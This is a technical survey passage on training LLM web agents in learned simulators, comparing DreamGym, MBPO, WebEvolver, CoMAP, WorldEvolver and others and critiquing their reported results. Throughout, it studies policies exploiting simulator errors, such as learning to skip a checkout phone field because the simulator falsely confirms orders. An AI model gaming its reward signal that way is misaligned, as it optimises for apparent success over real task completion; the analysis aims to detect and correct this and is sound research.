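DreamGym's simulator is a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. At each step it receives the task, the session so far and a few similar steps from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. DreamGym finds these steps by converting the current page and action into a vector and retrieving the stored steps whose vectors point in the most similar directions. When the agent clicks "Add to Cart", for example, the simulator may receive examples of what similar clicks led to. The simulator then writes out its reasoning about the action's effect, describes the next page and assigns the reward.

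Chen and colleagues trained the simulator on recorded transitions, each consisting of a page, an action and the page that followed. A stronger language model explained in writing why each action had led to that result, and the simulator learned to produce the explanation before the next page.

The replay buffer starts with real sessions and grows as the policy trains, so that the retrieved examples reflect the agent's current behavior. But when no real rollouts are running, every session added is simulated. If the simulator wrongly generates a confirmation page for an order without a phone number, that page could later be retrieved as an example of how checkout works.

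DreamGym also generates its own tasks. For a task that the policy has attempted n times, with rewards $r_i$ and mean reward $\bar r$, it calculates the variance

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, the variance of a task's rewards equals p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed. Two successes in eight attempts give a variance of 0.19, four give the maximum of 0.25, and eight give 0. The simulator generates new variations of the high-variance tasks, because mixed results show that a task is possible but not yet easy. A cap on the share of generated tasks keeps the original tasks in training.

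In Chen and colleagues' tests, removing any one of the three components lowered the success rate. On WebShop, it fell from 63.9% to 59.2% without the retrieved examples, 57.3% without task generation and 55.8% without reasoning. On WebArena-Lite, it fell from 13.3% to 9.7%, 7.3% and 7.3%, respectively.

Selecting tasks by variance can miss errors in the simulator. Once the agent has fully learned to skip the phone number, every simulated order succeeds and the variance is zero. DreamGym then generates variations of other tasks, as if the agent had mastered checkout. A developer who used the same rule to decide which tasks to try in a browser would leave out checkout too.

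In the sim-to-real variant, DreamGym-S2R, the policy trains in the simulator and then continues with ordinary reinforcement learning in the real environment. A set of rules or a small fine-tuned model converts real pages to the simulator's stripped-down format. Without this conversion, the agent would have to use part of its real practice adjusting to a new page format.

### What 5,000 real transitions added

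Chen and colleagues trained three models with both GRPO and PPO. The table shows success rates in percent after training on 80,000 real transitions, only in the simulator, and in the simulator followed by 5,000 real transitions.

| Model and algorithm | WebShop: real only | WebShop: simulator only | WebShop: simulator, then real | WebArena-Lite: real only | WebArena-Lite: simulator only | WebArena-Lite: simulator, then real |
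|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO | 62.1 | 59.3 | 70.5 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 13.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 65.0 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 66.1 | 68.3 | 72.1 | 6.1 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PPO | 59.9 | 60.5 | 66.0 | 6.7 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PPO | 64.2 | 58.1 | 63.9 | 4.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 68.1 | 65.0 | 73.7 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

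On WebShop, the real phase raised every score by 3.8 to 11.2 points. Five of the six agents finished ahead of their counterparts trained with 80,000 real transitions, and the sixth was 0.3 points behind. In the household text game ALFWorld, the real phase also raised all six scores, and four of the agents finished ahead. Chen and colleagues write that the sim-to-real agents "consistently" beat the agents trained from scratch, but they did not in three of the twelve comparisons.

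The real phase also gave the agents extra training, so some of the WebShop gain might have come from further practice of any kind. A second simulated phase of the same length would have tested that.

On WebArena-Lite, only Qwen2.5-7B with PPO improved noticeably. Of the other five scores, two rose by 0.6 points (one task out of 165), two fell, and one stayed the same. With so few tasks, a change of one or two tasks could easily be due to chance.

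The agents' low success rates may explain why real practice did so little there. A trajectory has about ten transitions, so 5,000 transitions are roughly 500 rollouts, or about 62 groups of eight. Under GRPO, an agent learns only from groups with mixed results. If every task were equally hard, an agent with a 60% success rate would get mixed results in about 61 groups, and an agent with a 13% success rate in about 42. Uneven difficulty reduces the number further. If the weaker agent had a 50% chance on a quarter of the tasks and no chance on the rest, it would get mixed results in only about 15 groups.

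### Reading the WebArena-Lite scores

Chen and colleagues write that all three models achieve success rates above 30% on WebArena, but their table shows 9.1 to 14.5%. The 30% is probably a relative improvement, since they report an advantage of more than 30% over all baselines in the abstract, and the simulator-only scores are at least 37% higher than the best baseline for the same model. In absolute terms, the gain can be as small as a rise from 7.3% to 10.0%.

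Chen and colleagues report that the sim-to-real variant improves on real training from scratch by over 40% with less than a tenth of the real data. However, only the WebArena-Lite scores improved by that much, and nearly all of that improvement came from the simulated phase. On WebShop, the largest relative improvement was 15%.

The table also lists "0" real data for agents trained only in DreamGym, because it counts only the data the policy trained on. To build the WebArena simulator, Chen and colleagues used 4,800 real trajectories, including successful runs by some of the strongest agents on the public leaderboard. At ten transitions each, that is about 48,000. The WebShop simulator used 3,600 trajectories, or about 36,000 transitions. The sim-to-real agents on WebShop therefore depended on roughly 41,000 real transitions, which is about half, rather than a sixteenth, of the number used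 by the agents trained from scratch.

The simulator may not need that many recordings, though. In a separate test, agents scored above 50% on WebShop with a simulator trained on only 10,000 transitions.

Conditions for real training on WebArena were also poor. Chen and colleagues could run only four servers, and so only four browser sessions at a time. They reset the sites only after the agent had gone through all the training tasks, so an order placed early could still be there hundreds of tasks later. Some sessions failed to run properly and the checking programs misjudged some tasks, but all of these results went into training.

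These problems affect two conclusions. Chen and colleagues report that DreamGym cut training effort on WebArena to between a third and a fifth of what real training took, but the difference would have been smaller with 40 servers. Their claim that DreamGym is the only viable way to train agents there by reinforcement learning also conflicts with WebRL's result of 42.4% on the same tasks, which came from real practice with Llama-3.1-8B. DreamGym agents built on that model reached 9.1 to 10.9%. The training recipes differ in other ways, but real practice on WebArena was clearly possible. DreamGym's real phase may have achieved little because this particular real environment gave unreliable feedback.

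### Short branches from real states

Researchers in robot control had an influential answer to the scheduling question well before web agents. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which interleaves the two kinds of experience very finely:

1. Train a group of seven predictive models on all the real data so far.
2. Take one step in the real environment with the current policy, and store it.
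3. Pick stored real states at random and simulate k steps from each with the current policy. In their settings, this produces 400 short rollouts for every real step.
4. Update the policy on the simulated data, 20 to 40 times for every real step.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and retrain the models at regular intervals.

Earlier methods often simulated whole tasks from the beginning, so a long task required a long simulation. MBPO instead starts each simulation from a state in the real data, which can be midway through a task, and simulates at most k steps from there, however long the task is.

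Janner and colleagues derived a bound that shows when a longer branch is worthwhile. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ be the largest difference between the current policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that collected the real data. Let $\varepsilon_m$ be the model's error on the states that the current policy visits. Both are total variation distances. With a discount of γ, the policy's real score can fall below its score on branched rollouts by at most

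$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\,\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + k\,\varepsilon_m\right].$$

This is a simplified form of their expression. The first term is the cost of starting from states that an older policy chose, and it shrinks as the branch gets longer. The second is the cost of trusting the model, which grows with every simulated step. Adding one more step to a branch of length k lowers the first term by $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi$ and raises the second by $\varepsilon_m$, so the extra step pays only if

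$$\varepsilon_m < \gamma^k\,\varepsilon_\pi.$$

With a discount of 0.99, a policy difference of 0.10 and a model error of 0.12, even one simulated step makes the bound worse. If the model error falls to 0.09, the best branch length is 11 steps, and at 0.08 it is 23, so a small improvement in the model justifies much longer branches.

The bound depends on the model's error under the current policy, which developers can measure only with fresh real data. A more cautious version uses the error on the old policy's data and adds twice the policy difference to cover the change. In that version, each simulated step adds more to the bound than it removes, so the best simulated rollout length is always zero. Janner and colleagues avoided this conclusion by measuring how models performed as the policy changed. Models trained on more data were more accurate under new policies, so the cautious version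 overstated the error.

In practice, the lengths of MBPO's simulated branches were chosen by experiment. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the branches stayed at one step for the first 20 epochs (blocks of 1,000 real steps), then grew steadily to 15 steps by epoch 100. On some other tasks they grew to 25. Single-step branches alone gave much of the benefit. Branches of 200 steps did worse than short ones, and with 500 steps the agent couldn't learn effectively. On the four-legged Ant robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a standard method without a model did after 3 million.

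Janner and colleagues also checked for exploitation by comparing the trained Hopper policy's score in the model with its real score. The scores were closely correlated, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate the real score. They credit the short branches, which give a policy few steps in which to exploit the model's mistakes. They also kept retraining the model on data from the current policy, so the experiment doesn't show that short branches would be enough to prevent exploitation with a frozen simulator.

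Like MBPO, DynaWeb starts short simulated rollouts from stored real data, in this case web pages. But its simulator doesn't change during training, so there is no reason to lengthen the rollouts over time. By MBPO's reasoning, as the policy drifts away from the stored sessions, training needs new real data before it needs longer rollouts.

A web page also gives a simulator a less complete starting state than a robot's position and speed do. A recorded cart page doesn't show whether the fax machine is still in stock or whether the account has a saved address, so even the simulator's first step involves guesswork.

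A fixed schedule for branch length treats every state alike, although a model may predict some parts of an environment much better than others. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the simulated rollouts to that estimate. On a shopping site, a similar rule might let the simulator run for many steps through search results but stop it at checkout.

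### Choosing which real runs to pay for

The closest work on language-model agents concerns automated research, where the expensive real step is an experiment rather than a browser session. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. Testing a proposal properly requires a complete training run, so during reinforcement learning another language model, GPT-6 Sol, predicted the result from records of earlier runs in its prompt.

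With a fixed set of records, the simulator put two proposals in the right order 72% of the time at step 16 but only 37% by step 128, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The gap between predicted and real rewards widened sharply after step 64, so the simulator would have appeared to work well in an early round of real tests.

One mistake that spread sooner was the simulator's prediction that a certain change to the optimizer would help the NanoChat family of models, when it actually hurt them. The share of NanoChat proposals containing that change rose from 30% to 79% by step 64. In the main version of the method, real runs after step 16 exposed the mistake, and the share fell to 8%.

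Lin and colleagues then compared three ways of using 200 real runs. All three started with the same 100 records, and training lasted 96 steps. The score is the average improvement in the new models' prediction loss, in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| The other 100 runs | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| The current policy's highest-rated proposals, in rounds after steps 16, 40 and 64 | 17.06 |
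| Random records, all added before training | 14.76 |
| Random proposals from the current policy, in the same three rounds | 10.84 |

In Lin and colleagues' comparison, spreading real runs through training worked best when the runs tested the highest-rated proposals and worst when they tested a random sample. Reinforcement learning is about to reinforce the highest-rated proposals, so an overrated one among them does the most damage, and a random sample can miss it. Lin and colleagues suggest that random runs may also add misleading records, which might explain why random runs did worse than extra records at the start. The comparison covers 60 test situations in one kind of task, so the size of the differences may not carry over to browsers.

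For a web agent, the equivalent would be to rerun for real some of the tasks it does best in the simulator. This goes against the usual instinct to spend real practice on tasks the agent finds difficult. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) follow that instinct in *EnvSched*, which schedules rollouts in working software environments. Half of each batch goes to tasks with a high predicted reward variance, and half to environments and tasks the agent has seen little of. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained this way did better after 40 steps than one trained on randomly chosen tasks did at any point in 120. But every rollout in *EnvSched* is executed, so the variance reflects what the agent can and can't do. When rewards come from a simulator, the most dangerous tasks are those where the agent always succeeds in the simulator but fails in the real environment. Their simulated rewards have no variance,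 so selecting for variance would miss them.

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, spread real runs steadily throughout training instead of doing them in rounds. Their agents write machine-learning solutions, and a simulator predicts each solution's score. In about 10% of the groups, the solutions also run for real. The scores below are average leaderboard percentiles on two sets of test competitions, MLE-Dojo and DSBench.

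| Training | 4B agent, MLE-Dojo | 4B agent, DSBench | 9B agent, MLE-Dojo | 9B agent, DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real runs only | 15.2 | 25.7 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Simulator only | 12.9 | 23.1 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| 10% real, simply mixed in | 13.5 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| 10% real, with two corrections | 16.4 | 28.8 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Simply mixing in the real runs helped, but not enough to match real-only training. With the corrections, the agents beat real-only training in all four columns, and the smaller agent needed 286 GPU-hours instead of 883.

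One correction uses the solutions that have both a predicted and a real score to fit a rising curve from one to the other, and then adjusts every prediction accordingly. The other changes how much the real groups count. Their weight is

$$\rho = 1 + \frac{\hat\eta^2}{\hat\eta^2_{\text{cal}}},$$

where $\hat\eta^2$ is the current disagreement between adjusted predictions and real scores, and $\hat\eta^2_{\text{cal}}$ is the disagreement at the end of a warm-up period. The weight can't go above 4. If one group in eight is real, that group supplies 22% of the total weight when the disagreement is at its warm-up level and 36% at the cap. The number of real runs stays the same, but they matter more when the simulator gets worse.

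The weighting rule would work for web agents without much change, but adjusting the scores would help less. Competition scores take many values, so a curve can lower the ones that the simulator sets too high. A web simulator's reward is usually 0 or 1. If only 60% of simulated successes turn out to be real, the curve gives every simulated success a reward of 0.6, whether or not the agent filled in the phone number. That reduces the influence of simulated rewards, but it doesn't favor the correct order over the faulty one. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it cancels even that reduction.

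### One budget, spent three ways

Suppose training consists of 100 updates, each with eight groups of eight attempts, and the developer can collect 5,000 real transitions. That is enough for about 500 real rollouts, or 62 groups, which is 8% of the total. One task in ten involves a checkout, so about six of the real groups do. In the simulator, the share of checkout attempts that leave the phone number empty grows steadily from 2% at the start of training to 99% at the end. In the real shop, orders succeed with a phone number and fail without one.

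A GRPO-trained policy can learn to fill in the field from a group of real rollouts only if the group contains both outcomes. The expected numbers below assume that the real groups don't affect the habit's growth.

| When the real rollouts run | Failed orders among 48 real attempts | Groups with both outcomes, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0.9 |
| Evenly through training | 24 | 3.9 |
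| At the end | 48 | 0.5 |

Real rollouts early in training provide almost no information about this habit, because the agent has hardly developed it yet. They are still useful for other things, such as recording pages for the simulator or getting a weak agent to its first successes.

Real rollouts at the end of training reveal the problem clearly but do little to fix it. Nearly every order fails, and when every attempt in a group fails, GRPO has no better attempt to reinforce. The same would be true of the 29 tasks in *AdvSim2Real* that always succeeded in the simulator and never in the browser. PPO is less limited because its second model has learned to predict success, so a real failure counts against the habit even when no attempt succeeds.

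An even schedule produces the most useful groups, but at 8% of the batch they can't outweigh the other 92%. In the checkout example, the real share had to reach at least 25% before training stopped favoring leaving the field empty. At 8%, the real groups would slow the habit's growth without reversing it. To benefit fully from them, the developer has to address the disagreement between real and simulated groups, for example by giving real groups more weight, correcting the simulator, or removing checkout tasks from simulated practice.

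The result changes if the agent still enters a phone number in some orders. If 70% of the final agent's orders lack one, the end is the best time to use the real rollouts, because almost all six groups will contain orders with and without a number, and no simulated rewards will counteract the real ones. DreamGym's gains on WebShop fit this case, since its agents already succeeded in the real shop more than half the time before their real phase began.

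One reason to split the budget is that a developer doesn't know in advance which habits will take over. A single real rollout is enough to detect a failure, even though GRPO can't learn from it alone. With 1,000 of the 5,000 transitions, the developer could run about 100 single rollouts during training on tasks with near-perfect simulated scores. If ten of those were checkouts, spread evenly over training, about five would fail, most of them in the second half. The developer could then stop simulated checkouts while the agent still fills in the field some of the time, and would have about 50 real groups left for the end.

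## How do fresh real rollouts correct the simulator?

A fresh real rollout shows where the simulator's predictions differ from what a browser returns. Developers can use those differences to retrain the simulator or store the real results in a memory that the simulator reads from. Both approaches have made simulators much more accurate in published tests, but there is much less evidence that they produce better agents. *WebEvolver* makes such corrections on live websites, but it filters out failed sessions, which would reveal when the simulator had wrongly predicted an order confirmation.

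### Why a fixed simulator gets worse

A simulator's average error depends on which pages the agent visits. Let $e(s,a)$ be the probability that the simulator mispredicts the result of action a on page s, and let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of policy π's steps that take that action on that page. The average error is then

$$E(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, e(s,a).$$

Freezing the simulator keeps $e$ constant, but training the policy changes $d_\pi$. Suppose the simulator is wrong 2% of the time on pages that were common in its recordings and 40% of the time on pages that were rare. An agent that spends 5% of its steps on the rare pages encounters an error on 3.9% of steps. If it later spends 30% of its steps there, the error rate rises to 13.4%.

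Getting better at a task can cause this shift. An early agent that gets lost in the search results rarely reaches the checkout, so a simulator built from its sessions has few checkout pages to learn from. A better agent reaches the checkout in most rollouts, so it depends on the simulator's least reliable predictions. Li and colleagues call this "coverage drift" in their survey.

### Comparing a prediction with the real page

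In outline, a correction works as follows:

1. Run the current policy in a browser, and record each page, action and resulting page.
2. Give the simulator the same page and action, and ask it for the next page.
3. Compare the changes it predicts with the changes that really happened.
4. Retrain the simulator on the real result, or add the result to its memory.
5. Test the corrected simulator on the same case before the policy practices in it again.

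Comparing whole pages would hide many errors, because most of a page stays the same after a click. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COMAP*, convert each page into a set of facts, Φ, and compare only the facts that changed:

$$\Delta F1 = F1\big(\Phi(\hat s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),\; \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big).$$

Here $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the predicted page and $s_{t+1}$ the real one. F1 combines the share of predicted changes that happened with the share of real changes that the simulator predicted. In the checkout example, the real shop adds an error message about the phone number, while the simulator predicts an order number and an empty cart. These changes don't overlap, so the score is 0 even if the menus and product details match.

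### WebEvolver's rounds on live sites

*WebEvolver* used Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than most in this field, as both the agent and the simulator. In the first round, the agent attempted 1,516 tasks on live websites, and the same language model judged which attempts had succeeded. The agent then learned to imitate the actions in the successful sessions, and the simulator learned from the same sessions to predict each next page from the previous page and the actions so far. In the second round, the improved agent attempted the tasks again, and *WebEvolver* added the new successful sessions to the training data.

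After the second round, the simulator generated training sessions for the final agent. These covered only tasks that the agent had failed on the real sites, and each ran for up to seven steps. The final agent trained on the real sessions from the first round and the simulated sessions that the judge accepted.

The table shows the agent's success rate on 473 WebVoyager tasks and 53 tasks from Mind2Web-Live, another benchmark on live sites. The last column is GPT-4o's overall rating of the simulator's pages, out of 100.

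| Stage | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Simulator rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.0% | 18.9% | 38.8 |
| Real round 1 | 38.7% | 15.1% | 43.2 |
| Real round 2 | 38.2% | 17.0% | 51.8 |
| Real round 3 | 38.7% | 17.0% | not reported |
| Real round 1 plus simulated sessions | 42.5% | 22.6% | 51.8 (from round 2) |

After the first real round, more real rounds alone didn't help the agent, but adding simulated sessions raised its WebVoyager score by 3.8 points. An agent trained on synthetic sessions made without a simulator reached only 39.0%, so the simulator seems to have helped.

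These figures don't measure the gain from updating the simulator. Measuring it would require a second agent trained on sessions from the round 1 simulator or the untrained one, and the main comparisons include neither. Li and colleagues credit WebEvolver with breaking the plateau of agents that use frozen simulators, but the agents that plateaued in this experiment were trained without a simulator.

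The improvement on WebVoyager was also uneven. The final agent solved 18 more tasks than the round 1 agent, and 14 of those came from the Cambridge Dictionary site alone. On GitHub it solved 11 tasks, down from 16.

An example in *WebEvolver* shows that a simulated session can be both useful and misleading. The task was to find the most popular machine-learning projects created on GitHub since the start of 2023. The simulator correctly produced the menu for sorting by stars, although its training sessions had never opened that menu. It then invented the search results, so the simulated answer was google/ml-metadata instead of mlabonne/llm-course. *WebEvolver* treats such inventions as a minor risk that may even make the training data more varied. This is reasonable when the agent only has to learn how to sort a list, but less so for a checkout form, where the invented result determines whether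 skipping a field appears to work.

Retraining mainly improved the first page of a simulated session. Between rounds 1 and 2, that page's rating rose from 50.5 to 72.9, while the third page's rating fell from 46.3 to 45.3. Most of a seven-step session therefore took place on pages that had improved much less.

### CoMAP's self-distillation

CoMAP updates its simulator on the pages the current policy visits. At each step, the agent drafts an action, the simulator predicts the result, and the agent decides whether to revise the action. The environment then executes the chosen action and returns the real next page. Early in training, the agent often sees this real page instead of the prediction, because a gate rejects predictions that look unreliable.

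The simulator learns from two copies of itself. The student predicts the next page from the current page and the action. The teacher, whose parameters are a slowly changing average of the student's, also sees the real next page. If the student writes "Order confirmed" after an order without a phone number, the teacher has the error message in front of it and should give the word "confirmed" a low probability. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's:

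$$L = -\log p_S(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) \;+\; \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D\big(q^T_j \,\|\, q^S_j\big).$$

The first term trains the student to reproduce the real page. In the second, n is the length of the student's own prediction in tokens, $q^T_j$ and $q^S_j$ are the two copies' probabilities for token j, and D measures the difference between them. The weight η is 0.5. The second term gives the student feedback exactly where its own text goes wrong, which training on the real page alone can't provide.

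Liu and colleagues measured how well different versions of the simulator predicted changes in WebShop.

| ΔF1 on WebShop | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 33.5 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 44.2 | 51.7 |
| Training on the current policy's real steps | 70.6 | 78.5 |
| The same with self-distillation | 86.4 | 84.7 |

Most of the improvement over standard fine-tuning comes from real steps taken by the current policy. Self-distillation adds 16 points for the smaller model and 6 for the larger one. In a separate test on ALFWorld, freezing the simulator after its initial training lowered its ΔF1 by 26.9% for the smaller model and 29.1% for the larger one.

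The effect on the agent is harder to isolate. CoMAP's agents solved 59.6% and 68.1% of WebShop tasks, compared with 52.4% and 64.8% for the best competing method with a fixed simulator. That is about 15 and 7 more tasks out of 210. But CoMAP also trains the agent differently, and the frozen-simulator test measures prediction accuracy, not the agent's success.

CoMAP's agent never practices in long simulated rollouts either. It uses the simulator to look one step ahead, and every action it chooses runs in the real environment. The results therefore show that a simulator can keep up with a changing policy, but not what happens to a policy that trains inside one. Long simulations remain difficult even after the updates. On the text-based science laboratory ScienceWorld, ΔF1 fell from 86.1 for one step to 32.4 when the simulator predicted ten steps from its own output.

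### Correcting a simulator without retraining it

Retraining a large model after each batch of real rollouts takes a lot of compute and can damage what it already does well. WorldEvolver, the system in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), changes the simulator's prompt and leaves its parameters alone. It keeps two kinds of memory. One stores every real step and retrieves the five whose actions share the most words with the current action. The other stores rules for preventing past mistakes, which a language model writes by comparing wrong predictions with the real results.

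They tested WorldEvolver in two text games. With Gemma-4-26B as the simulator, it predicted the next observation exactly in the following percentages of cases.

| Memory | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Rules only | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| Real steps only | 47.2% | 34.7% |
| Both | 52.9% | 51.6% |

Stored examples helped far more than rules, although in ScienceWorld the rules helped a lot once the simulator had examples. Some of the benefit came from experience gathered in earlier sessions. When Zhang and colleagues cleared the memory before each session, accuracy fell to 43.9% in ALFWorld and 20.7% in ScienceWorld.

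Better predictions had only a modest effect on the agent, which consulted the simulator while acting and received no training. With Gemma as both agent and simulator, and five attempts per task, one kind of agent solved 35 of 134 ALFWorld tasks instead of 32, and 47 of 90 ScienceWorld tasks instead of 40. With the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, WorldEvolver helped in two comparisons and hurt in two. An agent can often recover from a bad prediction once it sees the real result, so these small gains may understate the value of accurate predictions in training, where the agent sees no real result.

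Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training*, also put real pages in the simulator's prompt, but they collect all of them beforehand. One version of their system, UI-Simulator, searches a small, fixed store for a similar situation and adds the page that followed to the prompt. If the current policy finds a new way to exploit the simulator's errors, this process does not add the real outcome to the store.

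Retrieving the real pages helped more on phones than on the web. An 8-billion-parameter agent solved 6.40% of WebArena tasks with retrieval and 6.28% without it, a difference of one task out of 812. On the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, a 7-billion-parameter agent solved 12.9% of tasks with retrieval and 8.6% without it, or 15 tasks instead of 10.

Wang and colleagues used the same method to collect a similar number of sessions directly in the real environments. Agents trained on those sessions did worse, scoring 4.31% on WebArena. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the many real searches that found nothing and to some pages that required a login. Such sessions may be poor examples for training a policy, but they are more useful for correcting a simulator, because an agent needs to learn that a search can return nothing.

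A second version, UI-Simulator-Grow, repeatedly generates new practice sessions based on tasks of medium difficulty for the agent. It raised the WebArena score to 7.14% with about a third less training data. The new sessions are variations on earlier simulated ones, such as a search for slippers modeled on a search for running shoes. The agent improves each round, but the process adds no new real pages, so a false confirmation page can appear in every variation.

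### Teaching the agent to predict better

Real rollouts can also correct the agent's own expectations. *Dyna-Think* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter agent to imagine the result of an action in its reasoning before taking it. The agent then worked in real software on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop and browser tasks. GPT-4o compared what the agent had imagined with what happened and wrote a critique, and the agent learned to write such critiques itself. In one example, the agent plans to copy a file into a folder, and the critique is that it should first check that the folder exists.

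Yu and colleagues compared this with training the agent to predict the next screen or the changes to it. Critiques worked best, according to the survey by Li and colleagues. A critique focuses on the part of the prediction that matters for the next action. For a rejected order, it could be just "fill in the phone number first."

*Dyna-Mind* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a later method from largely the same group, brings this kind of correction into GRPO. The agent writes a plan several steps long, and the real environment executes it. After seeing the results, the agent rewrites its reasoning and plan. Half of each group consists of these revised attempts, with the real results removed from the prompt so that the agent learns to write the better plan without having seen the outcome. The other half consists of ordinary attempts. The agent also gets a separate reward for revisions that solve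 the task and score above the average of both halves.

Yu and colleagues tested Dyna-Mind on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), ALFWorld and AndroidWorld, and found that the real intermediate results improved both the policy and its predictions. The method suits environments that can return to an earlier state, because the agent tries out a plan before replacing it, and in a live shop that trial might already have placed the order.

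Neither method gives the agent a separate simulator to exploit. If the agent wrongly predicts that an order will go through, the real environment still rejects the order and the attempt gets no reward. But every training rollout needs a real environment, so these methods don't avoid the browser sessions that a simulator is meant to replace.

### Which systems collect new real experience?

Descriptions such as "co-evolving" and "growing" don't show whether a system has seen any new real pages.

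| System | New real steps during the process? | What they change |
|---|---|---|
| WebEvolver | Yes, in rounds on live sites | The agent and the simulator |
| CoMAP | Yes, at every step | The agent and the simulator |
| WorldEvolver | Yes, at every step | The simulator's memory |
| Dyna-Think, Dyna-Mind | Yes | The agent, including its predictions |
| UI-Simulator with retrieval | No, it uses a fixed store | Nothing |
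| UI-Simulator-Grow | No, it recycles simulated sessions | Nothing |
| DynaWeb | No, it uses stored sessions | Nothing |

DynaWeb's row is based on the account by Ding and colleagues, who trained one simulator for live sites and another for WebArena before training the agents. They describe no later update to either, so DynaWeb's simulators are fixed, although the survey by Li and colleagues groups DynaWeb with methods that update their simulators. DreamGym's replay buffer also gains no new real pages during simulated training.

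### Correcting one false confirmation

Suppose the simulator's recordings contain 400 completed checkouts, all with a phone number. After some simulated training, the policy leaves the number out 95% of the time. The developer runs 20 checkouts on a hosted copy of the shop. The shop rejects the 19 orders without a number and accepts the other one, while the simulator predicts a confirmation for all 20.

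Storing the 19 rejections may not be enough to correct the simulator. A memory like WorldEvolver's searches by action, so the click on "Place Order" looks the same whether or not the field is empty. If the memory holds all 420 checkouts and breaks ties at random, it retrieves five confirmations and no rejections 79% of the time. The search has to consider the state of the form too. The last stage of UI-Simulator's retrieval does this by matching the current page as well as the earlier actions.

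Retraining can fail in a similar way. A simulator that ignores the phone field would learn that about 5% of orders fail at random, so the exploit would still earn almost as much reward as before. If the developer repeats the 19 rejections too often in training, the simulator may start to reject completed forms too. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, which builds a fixed rulebook from old sessions, uses counterexamples to narrow a rule. Retraining should do the same here, changing "Place Order leads to a confirmation" to "Place Order leads to a confirmation if the phone number is present."

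The retest needs at least two versions of the same form. The simulator should return an error when the phone number is missing and a confirmation when it is filled in. Leaving the number blank on another shop's form, where it is optional, would show whether the simulator now wrongly requires it there too.

After the corrected simulator passes its test, the policy still tends to leave out the number. It can learn from a GRPO group only if at least one of the eight attempts fills in the number and succeeds. The table assumes that the corrected simulator accepts every order with a number and that an attempt ends when the simulator rejects its order.

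| Attempts that fill in the number | Groups with at least one success | Average number of groups until the first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 3 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 125 |

In the worst of these cases, the policy needs about 1,000 attempts to produce one useful group. That many attempts are much easier to run in a simulator than in a real browser. A few real rollouts can reveal the error, and the policy can then unlearn it by practicing in the corrected simulator.

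Expert trajectories also become much more useful after the correction. Simulated orders without a number now fail, so adding expert successes to a group can teach the policy to fill in the number field even if it never does so on its own.

If the rollout continues after the error message, the agent may discover a third option, which is to submit the empty form, read the error and then type the number. This earns the full reward and works in the real shop, but it takes an extra step. A small penalty for each step would favor filling in the form correctly the first time.

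The developer also has to deal with sessions generated before the correction, because the policy will keep imitating any simulated orders in the training data that succeeded without a phone number. Running the same actions through the corrected simulator would identify most of these false successes.

### Missing failures, rare pages and forgetting

The correction above depends on the 19 failed orders, which WebEvolver's filter would remove. WebEvolver trains its simulator on the same successful sessions as its agent, so the simulator's training data would include only the one order with a phone number, making it slightly more likely to predict that "Place Order" works. A rejection would pass the filter only if the agent then fixed the error and completed the order in the same session.

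An agent that learns by imitation needs good examples, but a simulator also needs examples of what happens after bad actions. Developers can easily meet both needs without any extra browsing by training the agent on only the good sessions and the simulator on all of them, including the failures. Liu and colleagues describe training CoMAP's simulator on the executed steps without selecting for success.

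Coverage is harder to fix because real rollouts correct only the pages they reach. A correction at one shop's checkout may not apply to another shop, and once a policy stops using a feature, its rollouts no longer reveal the simulator's errors there. Some mismatches come from changes on the real site rather than from simulator errors. An order for a fax machine may fail because the machine has just sold out or the site is briefly down, and the page before the click may look the same as in a successful order. Retraining on such a case could teach the simulator a false rule.

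WorldEvolver removes false rules slowly. Each rule starts with a score of 1 and loses 1/m whenever a real result contradicts it, where m is the number of rules in memory. With 20 rules, a false one stays in the prompt until real results have contradicted it 20 times, and with more rules, removing it takes more contradictions.

Each method also has to preserve what the simulator has already learned. WebEvolver adds new sessions to the old ones, and CoMAP's teacher changes slowly, which discourages abrupt shifts. Memory-based systems avoid overwriting parameters, but an old correction helps only if the search retrieves it. UI-Simulator-Grow replays the most typical tasks from its previous round to stop the agent from forgetting them. Typical cases aren't enough to correct a simulator. A rejected order is rare in the recordings, so a replay set chosen this way could easily leave it out, and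 the simulator could falsely confirm the order again in a later round.

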